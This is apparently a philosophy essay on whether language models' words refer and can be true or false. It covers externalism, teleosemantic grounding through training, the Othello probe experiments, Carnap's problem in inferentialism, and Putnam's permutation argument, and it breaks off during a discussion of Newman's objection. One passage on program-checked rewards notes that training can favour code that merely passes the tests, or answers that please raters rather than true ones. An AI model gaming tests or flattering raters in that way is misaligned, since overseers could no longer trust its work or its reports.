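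Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), object that externalism covers only a narrow class of words. The history of "Peano" leads back to a person, but it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" or "mathematics" would lead back to. The reference of "here" depends on where the speaker is, and a model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. As *internalists*, they explain meaning by what happens in the minds of language users. They hold that people, rather than words, refer to things, and that models lack the mental structures that allow people to do so.

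Baggio and Murphy also want to be able to call a model's statements false. They worry that if "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only as users interpret it, we could evaluate a model's outputs only by comparing rival interpretations. They suggest that an output can be *about* whatever it would be about if a person had produced it, even though the model can't refer to anything. This seems to be enough for truth and falsity, since the sentence would then be about Peano and would be false if he never taught in Bologna. But by the same test, an ant's trail that spelled out the sentence would also be about Peano. To exclude the trail, Baggio and Murphy would need something like the history that externalists appeal to.

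### Names that a model invents

A model can't inherit the reference of a name it has just made up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it.

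If models have no intentions, the intentions that give these names their reference must be someone else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who gave feedback in fine-tuning | Base models could probably do the task well enough too |
| The model's creators | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred |
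| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If a frog evolved to croak "rain" before wet days, a listener could learn from it, but its croak would have no linguistic meaning |

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, another reply to Koch, considers the second possibility for names in general. It argues that ChatGPT's names aren't connected to human chains of communication, but that its outputs can still be true or false because of what its designers intended. Lederman and Mahowald consider the fourth the most promising for bibliotechnism. They also suggest that the model itself might have the intention. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist could make a good case that language models have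 beliefs and intentions, but they don't endorse the theory.

The Robespierre example is less convincing than the picture. Kripke allowed a description to give a name its reference, and the words in GPT-4's description could all have inherited their reference from the training text. But the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just fairly well. He served on the same committee, went to the guillotine with Robespierre and had written a satirical poem against the monarchy. If "Marion Starlight" definitely refers to Robespierre, something in the model must make it refer to him rather than to Saint-Just. Invented names are therefore a real problem for bibliotechnism, but established names such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" don't raise it.

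### A model that has learned almost nothing

Søgaard thinks externalism makes understanding too easy. If a causal connection to the training text is enough for understanding, then a model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would understand language. He also imagines two models trained on the same text that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on a chance connection between Benny and doors. If this was the only example of door-slamming in the text, Søgaard argues, externalists have no reason to say that the first model understands the sentence better.

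The objection works against an externalist theory of understanding, but Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, is mainly defending a claim about reference. Luke refers to Peano even though he understands very little about him. An externalist can say that "door" refers to doors in both models' outputs and still think the first model understands more, because it makes better inferences. The model that has learned only about full stops would mostly produce gibberish, so its sentences would fail Lederman and Mahowald's test even if some of its words referred.

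This reply gives inferential role a much smaller part than conceptual role theorists wanted. A model must be able to put words together intelligibly, and it may need to keep track of which Paris is under discussion. But it could make terrible inferences about Peano and still refer to him.

### False of the world

If a model's words inherit their reference from the training text, its sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false because the capital is Canberra, however a reader interprets it. A generous reader who takes "capital" to mean "largest city" has misread the sentence. It would also be false if a base model produced it, since the words would have the same history.

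None of this is a reason to expect a model's statements to be true. The article that connected Luke with Peano also gave him a false belief about Peano. Similarly, "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is as intelligible as a sentence with the right date, so a model can be perfectly sensitive to intelligibility and still get the date wrong. If every page about Peano in the training text were mistaken about what he proved, the model's "Peano" would still refer to him on Kripke's account, but the model would probably repeat the mistakes.

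## The case that training selects states that track the world

The history of a name can connect a model's "Sydney" with the city, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be right about Sydney. Training could do both, because it preserves whatever helps a model score well and changes what doesn't. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process can make a model's internal states be about the world, and so right or wrong about it, however a reader interprets the output.

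"The Vector Grounding Problem" adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to neural networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand language or have minds. They think a model's states could represent things in the same way that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them.

### Five kinds of grounding

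Researchers use the word "grounding" for several relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | The word or internal state with dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The word with stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | The word with other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding of the word with another's |
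| Epistemic | The word with a store of information, such as a database about dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect one representation with another. A mental image of a dog can't make the word "dog" refer to dogs unless the image is already about them.

Inferential role is a form of relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of sentences are coherent, and coherence doesn't determine which one fits our world. They make a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

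They use a thought experiment to show that adding sensory data wouldn't be enough. In it, millions of people have an implant from birth that records everything they perceive and do, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would associate "dog" with many different sights and sounds. But it would still be learning from records of people's contact with the world, as a language model does, so these associations alone wouldn't make its states about dogs.

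### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be referentially grounded. It must carry information about something, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured it because it carried that information.

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. A text-only model's states can carry information about enriched uranium through the people who wrote about it, which is also how most of us know about it. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) doubts that the connection is close enough, since people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. But people don't have to be in Sydney when they write about it for their text to carry information about which city is Australia's capital. If Australia had chosen Sydney instead of Canberra,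 they would have written different things about both cities.

Carrying information isn't enough to give a state content, because a state with content can be mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire, but if we see smoke from a stage machine and conclude that there is a fire, the mistake is in our conclusion. The selection condition makes error possible by giving a state a *function*, something it is supposed to do even when it fails. Theories that explain content this way are called *teleosemantic*.

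*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) discusses the usual example, a frog catching flies. Certain cells in the frog's eye fire when a fly passes, and its tongue strikes. Frogs have these cells because ancestors that had them caught more flies. When the cells fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as a fly, because their function is to detect flies.

Roughly, if selection favoured a state because it carried the information that p, the state is correct if p is true and incorrect otherwise. The state doesn't have to be reliable. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm does them less harm than being eaten, but their alarm is still about predators. Similarly, a model that was often wrong about capitals could still have states about capitals.

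### Fine-tuning for accurate answers

The content of a model's states therefore depends on what its training favoured. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write that the capital is Warsaw. The output "Warsaw" is then a wrong answer to a question about Poland but a correct prediction of the text. Williams decides whether the model's task is to answer the question or predict the text by looking at its training, which for a base model rewards only prediction.

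Coelho Mollo and Millière's stronger argument is based on fine-tuning. Developers usually tell the people who rate a model's answers to judge them partly on truthfulness, so they argue that the model acquires the *ultimate* function of producing accurate answers, although its *proximate* function is still to predict tokens. In a blog post about the paper, they explain that states which help the model answer truthfully persist because they carry information about the world. The chatbot's sentence about Sydney would then be false because the states that produced it had failed to do what training favoured them for.

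But people rate answers to only a small fraction of the questions a model can answer. If nobody rated an answer about Australia, the states that connect Canberra with "capital" came from prediction, and fine-tuning may have left them unchanged. A defender could say that fine-tuning favours a general mechanism for retrieving facts, and that this mechanism gives content to what it retrieves. Similarly, human vision can represent bicycles even though it evolved before they existed. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how models retrieve facts as well as on the criteria developers give raters.

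The 2023 version also suggests that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function. If a user lists some colours with their numerical codes and asks for the code for cyan, there is a right answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that models process such examples in a way that resembles learning. But the model gets no reward for answering the prompt correctly, so it is less clear that anything has been selected.

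### Truth or approval

When people rate a model's answer, they record what they think of it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that a base model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs rather than the world.

Williams explains that frogs kept the habit of snapping at small black flying things because those things were usually food. A frog that eats pellets goes hungry, whatever it takes them to be. A chatbot, however, gets its reward for answers the rater believes, whether or not they are true. The truth of an answer therefore explains the reward only when it explains why the rater believed the answer.

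The facts often explain what raters believe. Raters who look up Australia's capital prefer "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, and a few careless ratings needn't change what the training favours overall. This defence is much weaker for questions that raters can't check or on which they share a mistake. If a model's states tracked what people accept, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would still be wrong, since well-informed people reject it. But the model could never be wrong when it repeated a mistake that everyone made.

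Cojocariu objects that a model is connected with the world only through people. When a frog's fly-detecting cells fail, the frog itself goes hungry. In fine-tuning, the rater has the connection with the world, and the model receives only a score for its text. Cojocariu concludes that training selects text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, without putting the model in contact with it.

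Having someone else set the standard doesn't seem to rule out content. A customs dog has no use for drugs and looks for them because its trainer rewards it for finding them, but its response to a suitcase can still be about drugs. However, the dog can smell what is in the suitcase, while a text-only model depends on other people for its evidence as well as the standard. This makes Cojocariu's case stronger than it would be if only the standard were borrowed.

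Cojocariu also imagines settlers taking a model to Mars, where it suggests stepping outside for fresh air. The settlers' use of words like "outside" adapts to their new surroundings, but the model's doesn't until it trains on new text. This shows that the model is out of date, but not that its states were never about anything. A frog in a room full of pellets would also keep snapping at them, and teleosemantics counts that as error. Cojocariu's deeper reason for denying that models refer is that grounding requires an organism's own experience of the world, and better answers from a model couldn't settle whether it does.

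### Answers that a program checks

Developers also train models on tasks where a program decides the reward. The RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* contrasts these tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that passes a test, with tasks that have no right answer, for which developers use preferences. Extending Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument to rewards decided by a program would remove the dependence on approval for some subjects.

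The argument works best for states about computers. Suppose a model writes a function to sort a list, and a computer runs the function on several test lists. The reward depends on what the function does, regardless of what anyone expects it to do. Training can then favour states because they carry information about how code behaves. If the same states lead the model to write "This function returns an empty list" and the function returns something else, those states have misrepresented the function. The same could be true of states about files, if the reward depends on which files exist at the end of a task.

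The check still has to be good. A function that gives the right output for the test lists and fails on every other list will earn the full reward. Training would then select for passing the tests rather than sorting lists, much as it can select for pleasing raters rather than telling the truth. More varied tests would reduce this problem.

A proof checker accepts a proof if every step follows by the rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the checker would also accept a valid proof from false axioms. Training with a proof checker directly rewards getting the relations between formal sentences right, which is part of their inferential role. It favours truths about numbers only if the axioms are true of numbers.

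A program can check a model's answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" against an answer key, but a person had to write the key or its source. Although the program applies this standard more consistently than a rater would, the standard depends just as much on what people believe. Unlike a city's status as a capital, rainfall can be measured with an instrument. If developers rewarded a model for its forecasts and scored them with a rain gauge, training could favour states that carry information about rain.

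The same selection condition applies to systems with cameras or bodies. CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, gets feedback only on which caption came with which picture. In SayCan, a language model breaks down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but SayCan's developers didn't train that model on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In their blog post, they are more optimistic about newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action with success.

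### Board games

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in some formal domains. Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Keeping track of every disc's colour helps to predict legal moves, but the lists don't state the colours.

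*Large language models learn to represent the world* describes how Li and colleagues trained probes to infer the board position from the model's internal activations. The probes succeeded, which showed that the activations contained the information but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probes indicated a slightly different position. The model then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position.

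The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* reports that researchers at the University of Copenhagen later trained seven language models to predict Othello moves. All of them developed internal representations of the board's spatial structure, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary text.

These experiments make a good case that training on prediction can favour a state because that state carries information about a game position. One could object that the position is just a pattern in the text, so the model has only relational grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a game has its own small world of pieces and positions, and that its rules are about these, not about the notation. By learning to predict the next token, the model also acquires the function of predicting legal moves.

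This reply is plausible for Othello but hard to extend to Australia. A complete list of a game's legal moves determines the board position, so the list can't be wrong about the position, and a model that tracks what the text implies also tracks the board. Text about Australia can be wrong, and a good predictor has to allow for its mistakes, just as an Othello model would have to allow for illegal moves if some games contained them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related worry, that models acquire such states by predicting text and not through "truth-governed inquiry".

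The Othello model's states needn't be about a physical board. A computer could generate every game in the training data without anyone placing a disc, and the model could learn the same states. Those states would then be about positions in an abstract game. They could be right or wrong about those positions, but that is very different from referring to a city.

### Two identical models

Søgaard objects to making reference depend on fine-tuning. Suppose developers fine-tune a base model that is already so good that the training changes nothing. The resulting chatbot has the same parameters as the base model, but only the chatbot has been trained for accuracy. If people then shared copies of both, some copies would refer to Sydney and others wouldn't, even though no test of the models could tell them apart, which Søgaard finds absurd.

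Teleosemantic theories faced a similar objection long before language models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, a creature physically indistinguishable from an ordinary person but with no past. If content requires a history of selection, none of Swampman's states are about anything. A defender can accept this, since a perfect copy of a banknote isn't money, and Twin Earth already suggests that two people can be alike inside and refer to different things.

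But we attribute content to a system partly to explain its success. Søgaard's two models succeed equally often and in the same way, so it is hard to see what we gain by saying that only one refers. A defender of that claim also can't say that fine-tuning explains why the chatbot has accurate states, since in this case they all came from prediction. At most, fine-tuning explains why the chatbot kept those states, because fine-tuning would have changed them if they had produced worse answers.

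The philosopher Nicholas Shea's broader account of selection may help. According to Williams, it includes evolution, learning from feedback, and whatever contributes to a system's own persistence. If a company kept a base model in service because its answers were accurate, and would otherwise delete it, the model's states would persist partly because they carry information about the world, even if nobody had changed a parameter. On this account, both of Søgaard's models could refer if people kept them for their accuracy. The drawback is that a model's reference would depend on how people use it after training, so an unused copy might still refer to nothing.

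### Contents that may not match ours

In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts, because its training is so unlike our history. For example, a state in an Othello model might represent a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. A chatbot's state for "capital" might track a mixture of seats of government, largest cities and answers raters tend to accept.

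In that case, the selection argument would give the state a truth condition, but not necessarily the one that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has in English. The sentence could be false, given the meaning its words have acquired through their history, while the state that produced it was correct by its own truth condition. This is mainly a problem for judging honesty, because we would have to know what the state was tracking before we could tell whether the model believed the sentence.

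## Whether rules of inference fix truth conditions

Logicians can test part of the claim that inferential role determines truth conditions. They know both the inference rules for words like "and" and "or" and the truth tables these words are supposed to have, so they can check whether the rules determine the tables. Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, defend what they call *moderate inferentialism*, the view that the rules for a logical word determine what it contributes to the truth conditions of sentences.

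### "And" and "tonk"

An *introduction rule* for a word lets us infer a sentence containing it, and an *elimination rule* lets us infer something from such a sentence. For "and", the introduction rule lets us infer "A and B" from A and B, and the two elimination rules let us infer A and B separately from "A and B".

A *valuation* is any assignment of true or false to every sentence. A valuation is *admissible* if it never makes all the premises of a valid argument true and its conclusion false. Every admissible valuation gives "and" its usual truth table. This is because, as in Peacocke's account of conjunction, any other table would let one of the three rules for "and" lead from truths to a falsehood.

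Not every set of rules fixes truth conditions. In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with an introduction rule that lets us infer "A tonk B" from A and an elimination rule that lets us infer B from "A tonk B". Given that Canberra is inland, we can infer "Canberra is inland tonk Sydney is on the moon", and then "Sydney is on the moon". No truth table fits these rules. If A is true and B is false, the introduction rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false.

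Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that the rules for a new word must be *conservative*, meaning they mustn't let us prove any sentence in the old vocabulary that we couldn't prove before. Another reply goes back to the logician Gerhard Gentzen's 1934 remark that introduction rules in effect define a symbol and elimination rules draw out the consequences. Michael Dummett called the required fit between them *harmony*. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, describe two tests for it. The first is that introducing a word and immediately eliminating it should give us nothing we couldn't have reached without the detour. "And" passes, because anyone who infers "A and B" and then A must already have had A. "Tonk" fails, because the detour is the only way from A to B. The second test detects elimination rules that are too weak, by requiring that we can take a sentence apart and put it back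 together, as we can with "A and B". "And" would fail this test if it had an elimination rule for A but none for B.

As Dicher and Paoli (2026) note, "tonk" has the introduction rule of "or" and the elimination rule of "and". They also list the conditions under which adding it lets us infer everything, which include being able to chain inferences together. The material inferences that interest Brandom can't always be chained, so adding "tonk" to them wouldn't automatically let us infer everything, though "tonk" still wouldn't have a truth table. *Talking with Tonkers* disputes the consensus that Prior refuted the view that any set of rules can give a word a meaning. But in a language with classical logic and "tonk", the only admissible valuation makes every sentence true, so any meaning the rules gave "tonk" would be useless for telling truths from falsehoods.

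Some ordinary words have rules of inference that don't fit together. Dummett's example was "Boche", an old slur that people applied to anyone German and took to imply that the person was cruel. A model can learn this role from old newspapers as easily as it learns the role of "and", but that is no reason to think that inferring "cruel" from "German" leads to true conclusions.

### Carnap's problem

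In 1937 Rudolf Carnap held that we can choose any rules of inference we like and that our choice determines what the logical symbols mean. As *Carnap on Quantum Mechanics* (2023) recounts, he later found that the rules of classical logic, the standard logic in which "p or not p" is always true, do not determine what its symbols mean. He published the proof in *Formalization of Logic* (1943).

A *theorem* is a sentence that we can prove without premises, such as "Canberra is inland or Canberra is not inland". Consider the valuation that makes every theorem of classical logic true and every other sentence false. This valuation is admissible. If all the premises of a valid argument are true on the valuation, they are theorems. Anything that follows from theorems is also a theorem, so the conclusion is true too.

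Neither "Canberra is inland" nor "Canberra is not inland" is a theorem, because logic alone doesn't determine whether Canberra is inland. The valuation therefore makes both sentences false. This is wrong for "not", since a sentence and its negation should have opposite truth values. The valuation also makes "Canberra is inland or Canberra is not inland" true, which is wrong for "or", since a sentence with "or" should be false when both its parts are.

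Brîncuș, in *Provability and Satisfiability*, emphasises Carnap's point that "or" now has no truth table, rather than a different one. "Canberra is inland or Sydney is inland" also has two false parts, but it isn't a theorem, so it is false. The truth value of a sentence with "or" therefore no longer depends only on the truth values of its parts.

Carnap's other valuation makes every sentence true, including "Canberra is inland" and "Canberra is not inland". It is admissible under any set of rules in which each argument has exactly one conclusion, because it never makes a conclusion false.

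Paseau (2019), in *Inferentialism and Meaning Underdetermination*, imagines someone who reasons in line with the theorem valuation. She accepts only theorems, but she reasons correctly from suppositions, so she will infer "P or Q" on the supposition that P. She is extremely cautious, but it is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning. Paseau suggests that inferential practice may therefore leave the meanings of "or" and "not" open. However, declining to accept a sentence is different from taking it to be false. If asked whether Canberra is inland, she would say that she doesn't know, whereas the valuation makes "Canberra is inland" false. The rules can't capture this difference because they cover only what to accept.

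### Several conclusions, and denial

Carnap's solution was to allow arguments with several conclusions. Such an argument is valid if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the premises are. One rule for "or" then goes from "A or B" to the pair of conclusions A, B. The theorem valuation breaks this rule because it makes "Canberra is inland or Canberra is not inland" true and both conclusions false. To exclude the valuation on which everything is true, we can add a rule from A and "not A" to an empty set of conclusions. An empty set contains no true conclusion, so this rule is valid only if the premises are never both true.

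This works, but Brîncuș mentions two common doubts. People rarely seem to draw several conclusions at once, and the comma between the conclusions seems to mean "or", the word we were trying to explain. Brandom also reads the conclusions in a set as joined by "or".

Timothy Smiley (1996) and Ian Rumfitt (2000) instead added rules for denial. Rumfitt writes +A for the question "Is it the case that A?" with the answer "Yes", and −A for the same question with the answer "No". Denying a sentence is something a speaker does with the whole sentence, so "−", unlike "not", can't appear inside another sentence. These two rules do most of the work:

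- from −A and −B, infer −(A or B)
- from +(not A), infer −A

A "yes" is correct if the sentence is true, and a "no" is correct if it is false. The theorem valuation makes both "Canberra is inland" and "Canberra is not inland" false, so "no" is correct for each. By the first rule, "no" should then also be correct for "Canberra is either inland or not inland". But the valuation makes that sentence true, so it breaks the rule. The valuation on which everything is true breaks the second rule, because it makes "Canberra is not inland" true without making "Canberra is inland" false.

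Greg Restall (2005) used denial to interpret arguments with multiple conclusions. He reads a valid argument as ruling out asserting all the premises while denying all the conclusions. This removes much of the suspicion that the comma between conclusions is a disguised "or". Hlobil and Brandom use a similar reading in their norms for accepting and rejecting claims.

This still assumes that either "yes" or "no" is correct, and the rules don't supply that assumption. If we counted an answer as correct only when the rules alone proved it, neither answer to "Is Canberra inland?" would be correct, and Carnap's problem would return for answers instead of sentences. The assumption is reasonable because Canberra's location makes one of the answers correct, but we can say this only if the question is already about Canberra.

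Murzi and Topey keep single conclusions but follow James Garson in changing what makes a rule valid. The elimination rule for "or" lets us infer C from "A or B" if C follows from A and also from B. They count "C follows from A" as satisfied on a valuation if the valuation makes A false or C true. The theorem valuation makes both "Canberra is inland" and "Canberra is not inland" false, so "Sydney is the capital" counts as following from each. The disjunction of those two sentences is true on the valuation, so the rule requires "Sydney is the capital" to be true too. The theorem valuation makes it false, so the rule excludes the valuation.

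Brîncuș objects that nobody can derive "Sydney is the capital" from "Canberra is inland". If the rule requires an actual derivation, as he thinks an inferentialist should insist, this case never arises and the theorem valuation is not ruled out. This seems right for someone who wants inference alone to fix truth conditions. Murzi and Topey can reply that they want only to show that treating the rules as valid determines the truth tables, and they define validity in terms of truth from the start.

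Another option is to change the logic, for example to *intuitionistic logic*, in which "p or not p" is not a law. *Carnap's problem for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2022) proves that only the standard interpretation of its connectives fits its valid arguments. But that interpretation isn't a truth table. One common version uses states of information, in which a sentence may not yet be settled.

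"Every" causes a further difficulty. Carnap described an interpretation on which the truth of "Every city has a mayor" requires both that every city has a mayor and that some unrelated sentence, such as "Canberra is inland", is true. We could still infer "Sydney has a mayor" from it. Murzi and Topey exclude this interpretation by stating the introduction rule so that it applies whenever "x has a mayor" holds for every choice of x, whether or not anyone can prove it. If every city had a mayor but Canberra were on the coast, the rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood on Carnap's interpretation.

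### Whether text displays denial

A text-only model can learn the rules for denial only if its training text shows people denying things. Rumfitt's signed sentences are questions with answers, which are common in interviews, quizzes, court transcripts and online forums. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? No, it's Canberra" clearly records a denial. The surrounding text often shows the denial's consequences, such as the other person withdrawing the claim or arguing back.

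The training objective treats "No" as just another token to predict. The absence of a sentence from the text doesn't count as a denial either, since nobody has written down most truths. When the next word is "Canberra", training makes "Sydney" less probable, but it does the same to "located", which could have begun a good continuation. Fine-tuning on preferences comes closer to teaching denial, because raters reject some answers, but they also reject true answers for being rude.

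A model would therefore have to learn denial from how people use words like "no" and "wrong", rather than from the penalties it receives in training. This seems possible. People who deny that Canberra is on the coast and deny that it is in Tasmania will also deny that it is on the coast or in Tasmania, and a model has to account for that pattern to predict their conversations well. Carnap's problem is therefore a weak reason to doubt that text can teach a model the meanings of "or" and "not", provided that the sentences these words apply to can already be true or false. Murzi and Topey can take the meanings of nonlogical words like "Sydney" and "capital" for granted because their question is only about logic, but here we need to explain those meanings.

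### Swapping two cities

Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even the truth values of all our sentences wouldn't determine what our words refer to. Imagine a language that is only about Sydney and Canberra. We can reinterpret it by swapping the cities and adjusting the predicates to match:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | Sydney | Canberra |
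| "Canberra" | Canberra | Sydney |
| "is the capital" | applies to Canberra | applies to Sydney |
| "is on the coast" | applies to Sydney | applies to Canberra |
| "is larger than" | Sydney in relation to Canberra | Canberra in relation to Sydney |

"Canberra is the capital" is still true, because "Canberra" now refers to Sydney and "is the capital" now applies to Sydney. "Sydney is the capital" is still false. The same holds for any number of things. Let a be the thing a name refers to, F the set of things a predicate applies to, and π any one-to-one rearrangement of the things in the domain. Then

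π(a) ∈ π(F) if and only if a ∈ F,

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "and", "or" and "not" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Every" and "some" cover the same things as before in a different order, so they make no difference either.

More powerful rules of inference don't help. Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026), in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic*, study a rule that takes infinitely many premises, one for each number, and lets us conclude that every number has a property. They prove that, with this rule, the usual axioms of arithmetic have only one model *up to isomorphism*, which means that any two collections of objects that satisfy the axioms have the same structure. The objects can still be different, so we could rearrange the numbers as we did the cities.

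Whether the swap shows that "Canberra is the capital" has no definite truth condition depends on how we adjust the predicates. If we swap what "Canberra" and "Sydney" refer to and let "is the capital" mean *is on the coast*, the sentence means that Sydney is on the coast. This is true, and it would still have been true if Australia had made Sydney its capital. On the ordinary reading, the sentence would then have been false, so this adjustment preserves its truth value but changes its truth condition.

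Putnam's argument allows a more careful adjustment. Let "is the capital" apply to a city if and only if the *other* city is the capital, and reinterpret every other predicate in the same way. If "Canberra" refers to Sydney, "Canberra is the capital" now means that the city other than Sydney is the capital. With only two cities, this is true in exactly the same possible situations as the usual meaning. For example, the sentence would be false on both interpretations if Australia had chosen Sydney. This adjustment rearranges the cities separately within each possible world, so each sentence is true in the same worlds as before. English\*, the language in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, rearranges the worlds themselves, and so changes the truth conditions.

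The distinction between reference and truth conditions matters because a truthful speaker needs sentences with truth conditions. If a model's "Sydney" referred to Canberra and its predicates were reinterpreted to compensate exactly, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would still be false because Sydney is not the capital. Donald Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate in this way but didn't think it mattered, because a theory of meaning has to get the truth conditions of sentences right and can assign references in any way that does so. The argument for indeterminacy also applies to everyone's words, so it gives no special reason to doubt a model's.

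### Two coherent stories

Putnam's swap starts with sentences that already have truth conditions. It doesn't explain how they got them, and rules of inference seem unable to do so, even with all the repairs to logic. Suppose Australia's capital must be either Canberra or Sydney. There are four ways to assign truth values to the two sentences:

| "Canberra is the capital" | "Sydney is the capital" | Do the rules allow it? |
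|---|---|---|
| true | true | No, because a country has only one capital |
| true | false | Yes |
| false | true | Yes |
| false | false | No, because one of the two must be the capital |

Two stories can follow the same rules of inference and still disagree about the facts, however many sentences are added to each. In one, Australia's federal parliament meets in Canberra. In the other, it meets beside Sydney Harbour, and the maps, treaties and bus timetables are all changed to match. Bertrand Russell raised this objection to the coherence theory of truth, pointing out that a sufficiently thorough story in which William Stubbs, a respectable Victorian bishop, was hanged for murder could be coherent. A method that searched a model's activations only for a consistent set of beliefs could not distinguish the true story from the false one either.

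We shouldn't expect rules of meaning to determine which account of the world is true. If they did, we could discover Australia's capital by thinking about the word "capital". The facts should determine that, but labelling sentences "true" or "false" doesn't connect any of them with Australia.

Putnam had made this problem worse in "Models and Reality" (1980) by showing that we can always interpret a consistent set of sentences so that they are all true, provided the world contains enough things. Max Newman had raised a related objection against Russell in 1928. If a speaker's words referred to whatever made the speaker's whole story true, the Sydney story would be true too, and no consistent speaker could be wrong.

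### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis replied in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. Some properties are more *natural* than others, which roughly means that the things sharing them are objectively alike. Having a certain mass is a very natural property. For a pair of cities, being on the coast is much more natural than being the city whose pair is on the coast. According to Lewis, our words refer to whatever best combines naturalness with fit to our usage. The usual interpretation of "is on the coast" is therefore better than the swapped one, on which it means that the other city is on the coast. A story can then be false because the interpretation that would make it true is too contrived.

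Putnam thought that any such condition would be "just more theory". If we add the sentence "Our words refer to natural properties" to what we believe, we can reinterpret "natural" and "refer" along with everything else. Lewis answered that the condition constrains what our words refer to, whether or not we accept a sentence that states it. This is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on the speaker being human. If a model's use of "coast", learned from text, fits the property of being on the coast well enough, naturalness could favour that interpretation for the model as it does for us.

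Appealing to naturalness requires objective facts about which properties are natural, and many philosophers find such facts mysterious. Naturalness is also least helpful for words like "capital". Being the seat of a country's government is a legal status, and it isn't obviously more natural than being a country's largest city. If a model produced only sentences about Australia and wrote that Sydney is the capital, reading "capital" as "largest city" would make that sentence true without invoking any strange properties. To exclude that reading, we have to look at the rest of the word's role, such as the inference from "Washington is the capital of the United States" to "Congress meets in Washington". But that inference helps only if "Congress" and "Washington" are also interpreted correctly, and naturalness is no more help with "Congress" than with "capital".

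## Whether structure learned from text can single out real things

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), Carnap imagined a railway map that shows which stations are connected but doesn't name them. Someone who knew the real network could still work out which station each dot stood for by counting the lines that meet at it and at its neighbours. Søgaard, Pavlick and Lyre think a language model's representations could be connected to the world in a similar way. If the relations among the representations match the relations among real things closely enough, the match alone might determine which thing each representation is about.

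### How a vector can resemble a colour

The vector for "red" isn't red, and its numbers don't resemble the colour. Søgaard's claim is about *second-order similarity*, a resemblance between two sets of relations. These invented figures show how it works:

| Pair | Difference between the colours | Distance between the words' vectors |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 40 | 0.2 |
| orange and blue | 90 | 0.5 |
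| red and blue | 110 | 0.6 |

The units differ, but both columns put the pairs in the same order. Switching "red" and "orange" would change that order, so there is only one way to assign the three words to the three colours. This works because the three distances are all different. If orange were exactly halfway between red and yellow, we could swap "red" and "yellow" without changing the order.

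A model can learn such distances from text because people use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences. Søgaard thinks a model with inferential semantics already has a *world model*, a network of concepts that covers much of everyday life and has some relations we can recognise, such as being a kind of something or being near something. On the structural view, this network can also supply reference, at least in principle.

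### Newman's objection

Newman's objection of 1928 is that a matching structure is far too easy to find. Take the vectors for "red", "orange" and "blue", and pair them with a chair, a lamp and a rug. Now invent a relation among the pieces of furniture by giving each pair the distance between their vectors. The furniture matches the vectors perfectly. In general, if R is any relation among representations and f pairs each representation with a different thing, we can define a relation R′ among the things by

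R′(f(a), f(b)) if and only if R(a, b).

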